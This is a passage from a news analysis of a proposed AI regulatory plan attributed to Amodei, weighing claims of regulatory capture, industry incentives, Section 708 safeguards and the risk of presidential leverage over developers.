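David Sacks calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules written for developers that can afford many lawyers would keep newcomers out. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

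The leading companies have a financial reason to slow down. Each more capable model costs more to train than the last, so a slower race could make it easier for them to profit. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has a financial reason to oppose a slowdown, as he does, because fewer new models would mean fewer chip orders.

UA.News cites a reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok, who argues that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and in private, and that business loses influence when the public cares about an issue, as it now does about AI. Amodei's proposal also lets states pass stricter laws and keeps companies liable for harm, which suggests he isn't trying to escape regulation. But the proposal leaves the regulator to decide which companies the law covers, so much of the lobbying would happen later, when fewer people were paying attention.

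Section 708 includes some protections against capture. Participants must be reasonably representative of the industry, the attorney general must report to Congress every year, and a federal court in Washington can order officials to release records they wrongly withheld. However, officials can close meetings to protect classified information or trade secrets, and many discussions of frontier models would involve one or the other.

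The president could abuse the process too. An official who can end an agreement at any time can also threaten to end it, and companies that kept cooperating after it ended would be open to lawsuits. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, developers might take the threat seriously even in an unrelated dispute. Congress could reduce that leverage by writing the thresholds and a right of appeal into law.
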